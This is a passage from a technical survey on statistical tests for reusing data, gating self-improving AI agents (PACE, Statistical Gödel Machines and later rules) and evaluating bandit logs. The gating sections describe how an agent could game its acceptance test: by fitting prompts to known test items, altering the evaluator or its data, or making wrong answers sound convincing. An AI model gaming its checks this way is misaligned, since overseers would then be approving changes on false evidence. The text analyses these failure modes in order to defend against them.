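*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) studies an easier special case, in which the analyst can sample from a known distribution and no record is more than $1/\lambda$ times as likely in reality as under that distribution. The number of records needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and the program runs fast. These assumptions hold with $\lambda=1/2$, for example, if an experimenter knows how customers were assigned to the study and only a yes-or-no response is unknown.

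Huh's program keeps a rough model of the data and answers from it. It checks each answer against the records and corrects the model only when the error exceeds a threshold. The number of corrections has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of questions, so a short list of corrections determines every answer the analyst has seen. The rest of the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all such lists, as with the Ladder. The drawback is that the amount of data needed for an error of $\tau$ grows with $1/\tau^4$ instead of the usual $1/\tau^2$.

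When records are dependent, adding noise to the answers may allow only about $n$ questions. To prove this limit, Rapoport and colleagues construct a dataset in which a few distinct records each appear many times. Questions about one group of copies barely move the overall average, but their answers gradually reveal which record the group contains.

### Choosing and certifying a policy on the same data

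Differential privacy is a strict form of algorithmic stability, the property that a procedure's output changes little when one record changes. *SNPL* (safe noisy policy learning) uses it to choose and certify a policy on the same records, without setting any aside.

The method starts from a finite list of policies. For each policy, it computes a lower bound on the gain over the baseline in every outcome that matters. It adds Laplace noise to the smallest bound and keeps the policy if the result exceeds a threshold of zero plus noise. It stops once it has kept a set number of policies. It then recomputes the lower bounds for those policies on the same records, without noise but with a stricter error probability. It returns the policy with the best estimated result among those whose bounds are all positive, or the baseline if there are none.

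The stricter error probability pays for the reuse. If the target is $\alpha$ and the selection is $\gamma/\sqrt n$-differentially private, the bounds must use

$$\alpha'=(\alpha-\delta')\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}-\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{2}}\right),$$

where the analyst may choose any $\delta'$ between 0 and $\alpha$. For $\alpha=10\%$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the best choice gives about 8.1%, so the bounds barely widen. With $\gamma=1$, only about 1.1% would remain.

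The main test used data from a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company. The 2,949 candidate policies were rules for deciding who should get a message. A policy had to raise user retention without increasing costs by more than half. With 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of simulated runs, while splitting the data or applying a union bound to the whole list did so in at most 34%. SNPL made no false acceptances in any run.

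The noise probably does little to make SNPL's bounds narrower. In the experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.1 and the method kept at most ten policies. By the paper's formulas, the noise added to each lower bound has a scale of at least 29, although the bounds can only lie between about −2 and 2. The selection is therefore nearly random, and the paper mentions in passing that SNPL chooses from a random subset. Its bounds are narrower because they cover ten policies instead of 2,949, and ten were enough because many of the candidates were acceptable. Choosing ten policies at random before looking at the data might have worked equally well and would have needed no privacy correction, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

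A simulation with a stronger signal fits this explanation. With 2,500 policies, the union bound over the whole list found an acceptable policy in 54% of runs, the best of three data splits found one in 51%, and SNPL found one in only 20%. The noise shrinks as the number of observations grows, but at these settings it would take about a billion observations to reduce its scale to 0.1.

SNPL also needs the full list of policies before it starts. It can choose among policies that a language model wrote earlier using other data, but the published method doesn't let the model write new ones in response to the results.

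## PACE and Statistical Gödel Machines: sequential tests and error budgets

SNPL requires a list of future versions in advance, which an AI agent that rewrites its own instructions can't provide. Such an agent also often has no fixed number of rounds. In each round, a language model proposes an edited version, and a rule decides whether this candidate replaces the current version. Most systems use greedy acceptance, which keeps the candidate if it scores higher on a small set of test items. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (SGM; Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replace that rule with a statistical test. PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate, while SGM limits it for a whole run.

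### A bet on each disagreement

PACE runs both versions on the same items, one at a time. It ignores items that both versions get right or both get wrong, and counts each remaining item as a win or a loss for the candidate.

The test works like a betting game. Wealth starts at 1, and before each win or loss the test stakes half of its current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Let $w_i$ be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let $\lambda=0.5$ be the fraction staked. The wealth after $i$ such items is

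$$E_i=E_{i-1}\,\bigl(1+\lambda(2w_i-1)\bigr),\qquad E_0=1 .$$

PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the items run out first, the incumbent stays.

Suppose the candidate is no better than the incumbent. Then, whatever has happened so far, the candidate wins the next item on which they differ with probability at most one half. The expected multiplier is $0.5\times1.5+0.5\times0.5=1$ if that probability is exactly one half, and below 1 if it is lower. No stopping rule can therefore raise the expected wealth above 1. Statisticians call a non-negative process with this property an e-process, and they read a large value as evidence against the assumption that the candidate is no better.

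Ville's inequality turns this into an error probability. Stop the game when the wealth first reaches 20, or after $n$ items if it hasn't. The wealth is never negative, and it is at least 20 in every game that gets there, so

$$20\cdot P(\text{wealth reaches 20 within } n \text{ items})\;\le\;E[\text{wealth at the stop}]\;\le\;1 .$$

The probability is at most 1/20, or 5%. This holds for every $n$, so it also holds for a game with no limit. For a general error probability $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$.

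This permits optional stopping, which means using the results so far to decide when to stop. An operator can check the wealth after every item, stop at any time, or add fresh items to a test that is still undecided. The same argument yields confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid at every moment. Analysts also apply these to logged data.

The bound is fairly tight. If the win probability is exactly one half and there are unlimited items, the wealth shrinks towards 0 in any game that never reaches 20. When a game does reach 20, its wealth is between 20 and 30, because the last win multiplied a value below 20 by 1.5. The average must be 1, so the chance of a false acceptance is between 1/30 and 1/20 (3.3% to 5%).

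### How large a gain can pass

Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so eight straight wins are enough. A test planned for exactly five differing items could accept after five wins, since a worthless candidate wins all five with probability 1/32, or about 3%. Being able to stop at any moment therefore costs three extra wins in this case. Each loss takes about 1.7 further wins to make up:

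| Losses | Wins needed | Lead at acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 11 |

PACE's default test set has 40 items. If the test uses each item once, a candidate usually needs about eight more wins than losses to pass, which means scoring about 20 percentage points higher than the incumbent. A candidate with eight wins and four losses scores 10 points higher, but its final wealth is only 1.6.

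The test's sensitivity also depends on the size of the stake. Staking half the wealth works best when the candidate wins about three quarters of the differing items. If it wins between 50% and 63% of them, the wealth tends to shrink even though the candidate is better, and adding items rarely helps. A smaller stake would detect smaller gains but take longer to confirm large ones.

### A planted gain and no gain

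ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which solved school mathematics problems under an editable prompt. The accept rule used 40 problems. ZayxShawn audited accepted edits on 120 other problems and labelled an edit false if it didn't raise accuracy on them.

In the controlled experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. In each of the five runs for each of the two larger models, PACE accepted only the edit that removed this instruction. Audited accuracy rose by 57 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 74 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. Greedy acceptance kept about three edits per run, of which 42% and 30% were false, respectively. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PACE also needed fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance (1,712 compared with 2,080) because it stopped early.

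This test was easy because a gain of 57 points is far above what PACE needs, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did equally well. The absence of false edits among five acceptances is also weak evidence, since the true share of false edits could be as high as 45% at the usual confidence level. With a milder instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average.

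The other experiment had no large gain to find, and the models answered with some randomness, so their scores fluctuated. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, while PACE kept two edits in total across nine runs (three runs for each of three model sizes). The audit seems to have labelled both edits false, because the 33% false rate reported for two of the models is what one bad run in three would give. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows up to a 5% chance of accepting each worthless candidate tested.

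### Reused items and several candidates

The betting argument requires that the next differing item be a win with probability at most one half, given everything known before the test uses that item. This holds for a candidate that is no better than the incumbent if the proposer fixed it before the items were drawn, but it can fail if the proposer has read them. Suppose the incumbent gets eight of the 40 problems wrong, and the proposer writes a prompt that contains the correct answers to those eight. The candidate then wins eight times in a row, each time with probability 1 given what was known beforehand. Its wealth reaches 25.6 and PACE accepts it, although it is no better on new problems.

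PACE tests every candidate in a run on the same 40 items. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem assumes a separate stream of items for each candidate, and treats the effect of reuse as "an empirical matter, not a theoretical claim". ZayxShawn argues that testing each decision at 5% keeps the damage small in practice. The experiments partly support this, but they covered only small edits to a prompt, and a proposer with more freedom could easily fit 40 items. If the proposer received no information about the items except which edits passed, the counting argument for a reusable holdout would give a proof that covers reuse, but each decision would have to be tested at an error probability far below 5%.

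The theorem also doesn't cover the best of several candidates. If eight independent candidates are all worthless and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 34%. Raising the threshold from 20 to 160 brings that chance back to 5%, but a candidate then needs 13 straight wins to pass. Picking the highest scorer of the eight and testing only that one on the same items, with a threshold of 20, would not fix this.

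Errors add up over rounds in the same way. A run that tests 60 worthless candidates on fresh items could make up to three false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds but dropped it because, at a level of 1%, it missed even the planted improvement. Dropping it may be the right choice for an operator who can easily undo a bad edit.

### A budget for the whole run

The name of SGM comes from the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is a program that rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for learning systems, so Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead. They give the run a total error budget $\delta$, such as 5%, and spend part of it on each attempt to replace the incumbent:

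1. The search proposes candidates and may screen them on development data.
2. The system freezes one candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves a share $\alpha_k$ of the budget for attempt $k$ and records this permanently.
4. It draws the confirmation data and runs the test.
5. It installs the candidate if the test passes and keeps the incumbent otherwise.

Each test uses up its reserved share of the error budget, whatever the result. If failed or interrupted attempts did not count against the budget, an operator could rerun a test until it passed by chance. The agent must also be unable to change the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the budget.

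To state the guarantee, let $\mathcal G_k$ be the query-time information for attempt $k$. Let $H_k$ be the event that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that SGM accepts it. Both versions are frozen, so $\mathcal G_k$ already determines whether $H_k$ holds, even though nobody knows the answer. The theorem has two conditions:

- Whenever $H_k$ holds, $P(A_k\mid\mathcal G_k)\le\alpha_k$.
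- In every possible run, $\sum_k\alpha_k\le\delta$.

Then the probability of even one false acceptance in the whole run is at most $\delta$. For a single attempt, averaging over the possible histories gives

$$P(H_k\cap A_k)=E\bigl[\mathbf 1_{H_k}P(A_k\mid\mathcal G_k)\bigr]\le E[\alpha_k],$$

where $\mathbf 1_{H_k}$ is 1 if $H_k$ holds and 0 otherwise. By the union bound, the probability of any false acceptance is at most

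$$\sum_k E[\alpha_k]=E\Bigl[\sum_k\alpha_k\Bigr]\le\delta .$$

The proof has the same steps as InvEvolve's but doesn't require a maximum number of tests. The shares can be unequal, and the system can choose each test's share based on earlier results, as long as it does so before drawing that test's data. If a run has no false acceptances and the scoring rule and task distribution stay the same, the incumbent's true average score never falls during the run.

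The first condition is the freshness requirement again. A budget doesn't help if the candidate has already been fitted to the confirmation data.

### Dividing 5% among endless tests

An endless run needs shares that add up to a finite total. One schedule in SGM is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right).$$

When we add these terms, each $-1/(k+1)$ cancels the next term's $+1/(k+1)$, so the infinite sum is exactly $\delta$. The first attempt gets half of the budget and the second gets a sixth. With a budget of 5% and PACE's half stakes, the thresholds would be:

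| Attempt | Share of the budget | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

If the operator knows there will be at most 40 attempts, they can instead give each attempt an equal share of the error budget, 0.125%. The schedule above gives the first five attempts more than this and all later attempts less, so it suits a search in which the operator expects large gains early.

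Wu and colleagues use two kinds of test. One is a betting test like PACE's, extended to scores between −1 and 1 and averaged over several stakes fixed in advance. Picking the most successful stake afterwards would invalidate the test. The other is an exact binomial test, which counts wins and losses in a sample of fixed size. The system may check its result only once.

### New draws from an old pool

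Because fresh items are hard to obtain, SGM may draw its confirmation data at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool that earlier attempts have used. Once the candidate is frozen, its gain on each item in the pool is fixed. New random draws are independent of one another, and each has an expected gain equal to the pool average. The test is therefore valid for that average, even if the candidate's author has studied every item.

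It isn't valid beyond the pool. If SGM drew 25,000 times from the recorded paths of the coin search, its test would correctly show that the majority vote's average gain on those paths is above zero, although the vote is worthless on new paths.

The draws must also be new. An operator can't count an old sample again or choose the candidate after seeing which items were drawn. If the pool is fixed and the score is repeatable, the operator could instead run both versions on every item and learn the pool average exactly. Random draws save money only when the pool is much larger than the sample.

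### What the guarantee costs

Wu and colleagues measured the trade-off on a problem small enough that every true gain can be known. The agent estimates 36 integrals by Simpson's rule, a standard numerical method, and can change only the number of intervals. Its score is the share of integrals it estimates to within a given tolerance. Each run lasted 40 rounds, and each candidate first went through a quick screen on eight randomly drawn tasks.

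At a tolerance of 0.001, accepting whatever passed the screen led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. SGM had no false acceptances in 2,000 runs, which puts the true rate below about 0.2%. SGM also raised the average final score from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used about 8.9 times as many evaluations (2,848 per run instead of 320).

The confirmation data, rather than the error budget, seem to have prevented false acceptances. A version that ran the same confirmation test at the 5% level every time, with no budget for the run, also had none. Its final score was within 0.02 points of SGM's, and it used slightly fewer evaluations. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even the quick screen made no errors, so SGM tripled the evaluations without any benefit.

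In four simulated settings, SGM's error budget lowered final utility. Candidates could be better, equal or worse, and the larger gains were either 0.25 or 0.10. Compared with testing every candidate at 5%, SGM reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. Final utility fell by about 4% when the larger gains were 0.25. It fell by about three quarters when they were 0.10, because SGM accepted 0.3 real improvements per run instead of 1.3. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of candidates that made no difference, so the budget is a poor trade if accepting such candidates does little harm.

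*Masked Erosion* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for agents that operate everyday apps. In a simulation based on recorded results, a betting test with an error budget removed most of the risk of false acceptance but also rejected most small real gains.

The cause is a loss of power, which is the probability that a test accepts a real improvement. Wu and colleagues calculated it for a candidate that wins 55% of the time and loses 45%, a gain of 0.10, with at most 512 observations per test. They also calculated the highest power that any test could have with the same data:

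| Test | Error level | Power of the betting test | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Attempt 1 | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Attempt 2 | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Attempt 10 | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Attempt 40 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the loss comes from the betting test's fixed stake of a fifth of its wealth. At that stake, the wealth tends to grow only if the gain exceeds a threshold slightly above 0.10. But by the tenth attempt, even the best possible test would miss this improvement about six times in seven.

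More data would restore the power. For independent gains between −1 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a test based on Hoeffding's inequality accepts a true gain of $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ if the number of observations exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\log\frac1{\alpha_k}}+\sqrt{\log\frac1\beta}\right)^2 .$$

Detecting a gain of 0.10 with 80% power takes about 1,800 observations at a level of 5%, 3,300 at the tenth attempt and 4,500 at the hundredth. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the attempt number, so a long run remains feasible if later tests can be larger. A fixed cap of 512, however, makes small gains increasingly hard to detect.

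### Two decisions about an image classifier

SGM's test on a real learning system consists of two decisions. Wu and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs into the 100 classes of ImageNet-100. In each round, they continued training the incumbent at three different learning rates and chose the best version on 13,769 development images. They then drew 25,000 samples from a separate pool of 49,968 confirmation images.

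| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Error level | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Gain on the development images | 11.7 points | 0.43 points |
| Wins and losses in confirmation | 3,941 and 954 | 401 and 405 |
| Gain in confirmation | 11.9 points | −0.02 points |
| Decision | Accept | Keep the incumbent |

An audit on 12,804 other images was consistent with both results. The first candidate raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second would have added 0.04 points.

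The run shows that the procedure works from end to end, including training a new candidate from the version SGM had just accepted. It provides little evidence about the budget, because a 5% test with no budget would have led to the same two decisions. The statistics were also hardly necessary. After four hours of training, the confirmation runs took about half a minute each, so scoring the entire pool would have taken about a minute and given the pool's exact average.

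In a later version of the work, Wu and colleagues no longer count improvements on the image set CIFAR-10 and the control task LunarLander as certified, because the lower bounds they had plotted were below zero.

### When acceptances run out

If each test can use only a limited amount of data, an endless run with a fixed error budget eventually stops accepting candidates. Suppose each test uses at most eight wins or losses. A candidate no better than the incumbent wins all eight with probability up to 1/256, or 0.39%. The third attempt's share of a 5% budget is 0.42%, so eight wins are enough to pass. The fourth attempt's share is 0.25%, so even eight wins are not enough, and from then on every candidate fails, however good it is.

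Wu and colleagues prove a general version. It requires a budget that adds up to at most $\delta$, and two further conditions:

- For every attempt there is a reference distribution of the data, representing no improvement, under which the test would accept with probability at most $\alpha_k$. This must hold even when the actual candidate is better.
- No set of results is more than $C$ times as likely with the actual candidate as under the reference distribution, and the same $C$ applies to every attempt.

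The probability of accepting at attempt $k$ is then at most $C\alpha_k$. Summing these bounds over all attempts shows that the expected number of acceptances in an endless run is at most $C\delta$. Since this is finite, the run accepts only finitely many times with probability 1.

If each test has at most $N$ wins or losses, $C$ is $2^N$. When $N$ is 8, the bound is $256\times0.05$, or about 13 acceptances. With the 512 observations used in the simulations, the bound is about $10^{152}$, which is too large to matter in practice, and small gains become undetectable long before the number of acceptances reaches it.

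If the tests can keep growing, no single $C$ covers them all, and the second condition fails. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every system with a lifetime guarantee must stop improving. Starting a new error budget would also let acceptances continue, but each new 5% budget adds to the total risk.

### Gates for reused items and several candidates

Several later acceptance rules address gaps in PACE and SGM. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, note that both guarantees rely on candidates being independent of the test data. Their method, REUSE, keeps one hidden test set for the whole run and tells the proposer only which candidate, if any, it accepted. As with the reusable holdout, the error budget has to cover every possible sequence of decisions. With eight candidates per round and two earlier acceptances, each candidate in round 10 is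 allowed an error probability of about two in a billion, compared with 0.045% for SGM's tenth test, and needs about 30 straight wins to pass.

That is practical with a large test set. Sun and colleagues did 30 runs of 200 rounds at each of two test set sizes, 2,000 and 10,000 items. None of the edits REUSE accepted were false, compared with up to 20.7% for other methods, and its final improvement was within 0.04 percentage points of the best. With PACE's 40 items, almost no edits would pass.

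*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, which tests several candidates at once. It runs the candidates and the incumbent on the same tasks in the same random order, so it computes each of the incumbent's scores only once. It can accept a named candidate, conclude that none is good enough, or run out of budget before deciding. On six recorded runs of a model rewriting its own prompt, it needed only 19.4% of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions. The guarantee covers only the fixed table of tasks, so a candidate fitted to those tasks can still pass, as with SGM's pool.

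Trading rules can be tested on new market results as they arrive. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) describes a method that freezes each rule when the search creates it, assigns it a share of a lifetime error budget, and counts only later market results. The search can't have fitted the rule to results that didn't exist yet, but the operator has to wait for them.

### Gates with a different target

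TRUST (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*) limits the expected share of accepted edits that are clearly harmful, which is a looser target than limiting the chance of even one error. Each acceptance makes more error probability available for later tests, so the tests don't become steadily stricter during a successful search. The experiments set the limit at 30% and counted an edit as harmful only if it lost at least 10 points.

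Gao and colleagues compared the rules in six settings, with five runs of 30 rounds each and 200 validation items. On average, 2.8% of the edits TRUST accepted were not improvements. One version of SGM's test accepted nothing in any run, and another accepted three edits in total. This is unsurprising, because with 200 items and a 5% error budget, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality requires a lead of 19 points even at the first attempt.

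TRUST also reuses its validation items and corrects for this with a setting the user chooses. At the value used in the experiments, the guarantee requires that reuse make a harmful edit look at most 0.02 better than it is, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the coin search the error was 0.20. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right setting from the data.

All these rules are based on an average, which can rise while one kind of task gets worse. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) adds a check that compares performance in each task category with its level at the start of the run. In 13 of 30 runs without any check by category, one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage, although the average had risen. With a check against the starting level or the best level so far, this happened in none of 30 runs. However, the full guarantee needs a lot of data. In simulations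 with 100 items per category, the rules accepted only one edit in 18,000 runs.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that approves a candidate only if its gain on failed tasks outweighs the largest loss the rule would tolerate on tasks the agent already solves. If tasks are scored pass or fail and the rule tolerates an average change of 5 points on solved tasks, it can't approve anything once the failure rate is below about 4.8%, even with unlimited data, because fixing every remaining failure would no longer cover the loss the rule has to assume. The paper's alternative rule measures each candidate's actual losses and can still approve improvements below that failure rate.

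An edit may also change how the evaluator responds, for example by making wrong answers sound more convincing. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) therefore checks the evaluator against a trusted procedure on a separate sample for every candidate. Lonkar has tested this only in a statistical simulation.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses SGM's error budget as one part of a larger agent. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when the agent's changes also alter the tasks and data it encounters. Sengupta left the gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

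## Bandit logs: policies tested on adaptively collected data

PACE and SGM run both versions on the same test items, and the bread shop's owner can replay any order from her notebook. Records of live decisions are usually less complete. Suppose a news site shows each visitor one featured article and records whether she clicks. If she saw the football article, nobody knows whether she would have clicked on the election article. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he plays. In a contextual bandit problem, the site also has some information about each visitor, such as her age group, before it chooses an article.

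For each visitor, the site logs information about her, the article it showed, the probability with which it chose that article, and whether she clicked. The site chooses articles partly at random and keeps updating its rule, so articles that have attracted clicks appear more often. An analyst wants to know what click rate a different policy, the candidate, would have achieved. Earlier clicks have influenced what the log contains, and if the candidate was found by a search that used the log, they have influenced the candidate too.

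### Keeping the events that match

The problem is easiest if the site picks each of its $K$ articles with equal probability. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, analyse a replay method for such logs, which *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) had outlined. The method goes through the log one visitor at a time and keeps each event where the candidate would have shown the article that the visitor saw. The replay estimate is the click rate among the kept events.

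The site showed each visitor the candidate's preferred article with probability $1/K$, whether or not she would have clicked on it. The kept visitors are therefore a random sample of all visitors. The method also works for a candidate that learns during the test, provided it learns only from kept events. Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of kept events is then exactly as likely as it would be in live use.

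However, the program discards $(K-1)/K$ of the log. Yahoo recorded about 40 million events on its front page over ten days in November 2009, with about 20 articles available at any moment, so a candidate could use only about 2 million of them.

During the same ten days, Yahoo served other visitors with a policy that chose the best article every five minutes. The replay estimate for this policy was very close to its live click rate on each day. For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues had to count repeated views of an article by the same person as one view. This was because people click less on an article they keep seeing, and visitors in the random log rarely saw the same article for long.

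For a candidate that learns, the method is right on average over many runs, but a single run can be misleading. In an example by Li and colleagues, a rule picks one of two articles based on the first visitor's context, with equal probability, and shows it to every visitor. Everyone clicks on one article and nobody clicks on the other, so the expected click rate is 50%, but every run gives 0% or 100%, however long the log is. Estimates for three ordinary learning rules varied much less. In tests on random halves of more than 4 million visits, the standard deviation of each rule's estimate was at most 2.4% of its mean.

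### Weighting by the logged probability

Few site operators want to show random articles to everyone. Suppose half of a site's visitors are young and half are older. The site shows article A to 90% of the young visitors and 10% of the older ones. Young visitors click on A 10% of the time and older visitors 2%, so a policy that shows A to everyone would have a click rate of 6%. But 90% of the visitors who saw A were young, so the click rate among the logged events that match this policy is 9.2%.

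Importance weighting corrects this. Let $h(a\mid x)$ be the probability with which the site showed article $a$ to a visitor with context $x$, and $\pi(a\mid x)$ the probability with which the candidate would have shown it. Each event gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{h(a\mid x)},$$

and the estimate is the average of $w_ir_i$ over all $n$ visitors, where $r_i$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In the example, a young visitor's click on A counts as $1/0.9\approx1.1$ clicks, an older visitor's counts as 10, and clicks on B count as 0. The expected estimate is the correct 6%.

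If the site chose among the $K$ articles with equal probability, a matching event has weight $K$ and every other event has weight 0. Importance weighting then gives nearly the same result as the replay method. The only difference is that importance weighting divides by the expected number of matches, $n/K$, instead of the actual number.

### Averages from a log that keeps learning

When the site's rule learns, a plain average can be wrong even if all visitors are alike. Suppose each visitor would click on A with probability 0.5. The first visitor sees A. If she clicks, the site shows A to the second visitor with probability 0.8, and if she doesn't, with probability 0.2. There are six possible logs:

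| First visitor | Second visitor | Probability | Plain average for A | Weighted average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clicks | sees A, clicks | 0.20 | 1 | 1.125 |
| clicks | sees A, doesn't click | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| clicks | sees B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| doesn't click | sees A, clicks | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| doesn't click | sees A, doesn't click | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| doesn't click | sees B | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

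The plain average has an expected value of 0.425, which is too low for the same reason as with the shop's discount. The weighted average has an expected value of exactly 0.5. A click in the fourth row counts five times, because it stands for the many second visitors who would have seen A if the first one had clicked.

The same cancellation works for any log. Let $\mathcal H_{t-1}$ be everything in the log before visitor $t$, let $h_t$ be the site's rule at that point, and let $q(x,a)$ be the probability that a visitor with context $x$ clicks on article $a$. The rule $h_t$ may depend on all earlier clicks, but it is fixed before visitor $t$ arrives. Therefore

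$$E[w_tr_t\mid\mathcal H_{t-1},x_t]=\sum_a h_t(a\mid x_t)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x_t)}{h_t(a\mid x_t)}\,q(x_t,a)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_t)\,q(x_t,a).$$

The site's probabilities cancel, and what remains is the candidate's click rate for a visitor of this kind. Averaging over visitors gives the candidate's true value $V(\pi)$, whatever happened earlier. The sum of the errors,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(w_ir_i-V(\pi)\bigr),$$

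is therefore a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next visitor equals its current value.

The weights correct the mean but increase the spread. In the table, the standard deviation is 0.63 for the weighted average and 0.43 for the plain average. The weighted average can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a click rate.

### A confidence sequence from weighted clicks

PACE's betting game turns this martingale into a confidence sequence. The analyst picks a possible value $v$ for the candidate's click rate and bets that the true value is higher. The wealth after $t$ visitors is

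$$K_t(v)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(w_ir_i-v)\bigr).$$

The analyst chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ before visitor $i$ arrives, between 0 and $1/v$. Since $w_ir_i$ is never negative, the wealth can't fall below zero. If $v$ is the true value, each bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. She rules out every $v$ whose wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, and the smallest remaining $v$ is her lower bound. If the true value is above $v$, sensible stakes make the wealth grow, so the bound rises as the log gets longer. For an upper bound, she bets in the same way on visitors not clicking, replacing $w_ir_i$ with $w_i(1-r_i)$ and $v$ with $1-v$.

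*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) builds such sequences for a site whose rule never changes. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves that they remain valid when the site updates its rule from the data it collects. The proof requires only that each event's estimate have the right mean given the past, so the events don't have to be independent.

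With such a sequence, a site can test a candidate policy without showing it to visitors, which Karampatziakis and colleagues call gated deployment. The current rule keeps serving visitors while the analyst tracks $w_ir_i-r_i$, whose mean is the candidate's gain over the current rule. The analyst deploys the candidate if the lower bound on this gain rises above zero and drops it if the upper bound falls below zero. In a test on images of handwritten digits, where a policy earned 1 for each correct label, the candidate's true gain was about 0.17. The 99% sequence detected the improvement after 657 records. An ordinary trial that deployed both policies needed only 440, but the untested candidate served half of them.

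### What the log has to contain

The site must record the probabilities it actually used. If it showed an article with probability 0.1 but logged 0.2, every click on that article gets half the weight it should. Yahoo's editors sometimes forced an article onto the page, and the log didn't record when, so Li and colleagues couldn't directly compare the replayed and live click rates of their learning rules. Instead, they computed the ratio of the two rates for each rule and found that it was similar across rules on the same day. The replay could still rank the rules, but its absolute click rates were less reliable.

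The log must also overlap with the candidate, meaning that the site had some chance of showing each article the candidate might show. Many learning rules don't meet this condition. An upper-confidence-bound rule always shows the article whose click rate could plausibly be highest, so all the others have probability 0. Thompson sampling meets the condition because it shows each article with the current probability that it is the best, although these probabilities can be hard to compute.

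A small overlap is enough for validity, but it takes a much longer log to reach the same conclusion. Suppose the candidate always shows one article with a true click rate of 6%, and the analyst wants to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is above 4%. With the best constant stake, this typically takes about 1,400 visitors if the site shows the article half the time, and about 14,000 if it shows the article 5% of the time.

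Large weights are a problem for bounds that depend on the largest possible weight. In an example by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are 5, but a bound like Hoeffding's must allow for 1,000. The main method of Karampatziakis and colleagues also needs a known maximum weight. The betting game above doesn't, because its lower bound requires only that weighted clicks are never negative. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead caps large weighted results at a threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound remains valid.

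A forecast of each visitor's response can reduce the spread. The analyst replaces $w_ir_i$ with

$$w_i\bigl(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\bigr)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a),$$

where $\hat q$ is a forecast made from earlier records. The mean is correct even if the forecast is bad. If the site shows the candidate's article half of the time, a good forecast reduces the variance by only about 3% when the click rate is 6%, but by almost 90% when the success rate is 94%, as it was for the candidate in the digit test. With a forecast, however, a term can be negative, and the larger the weight, the more negative it can be. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore cap the forecast when the weight is large, which keeps the wealth above zero.

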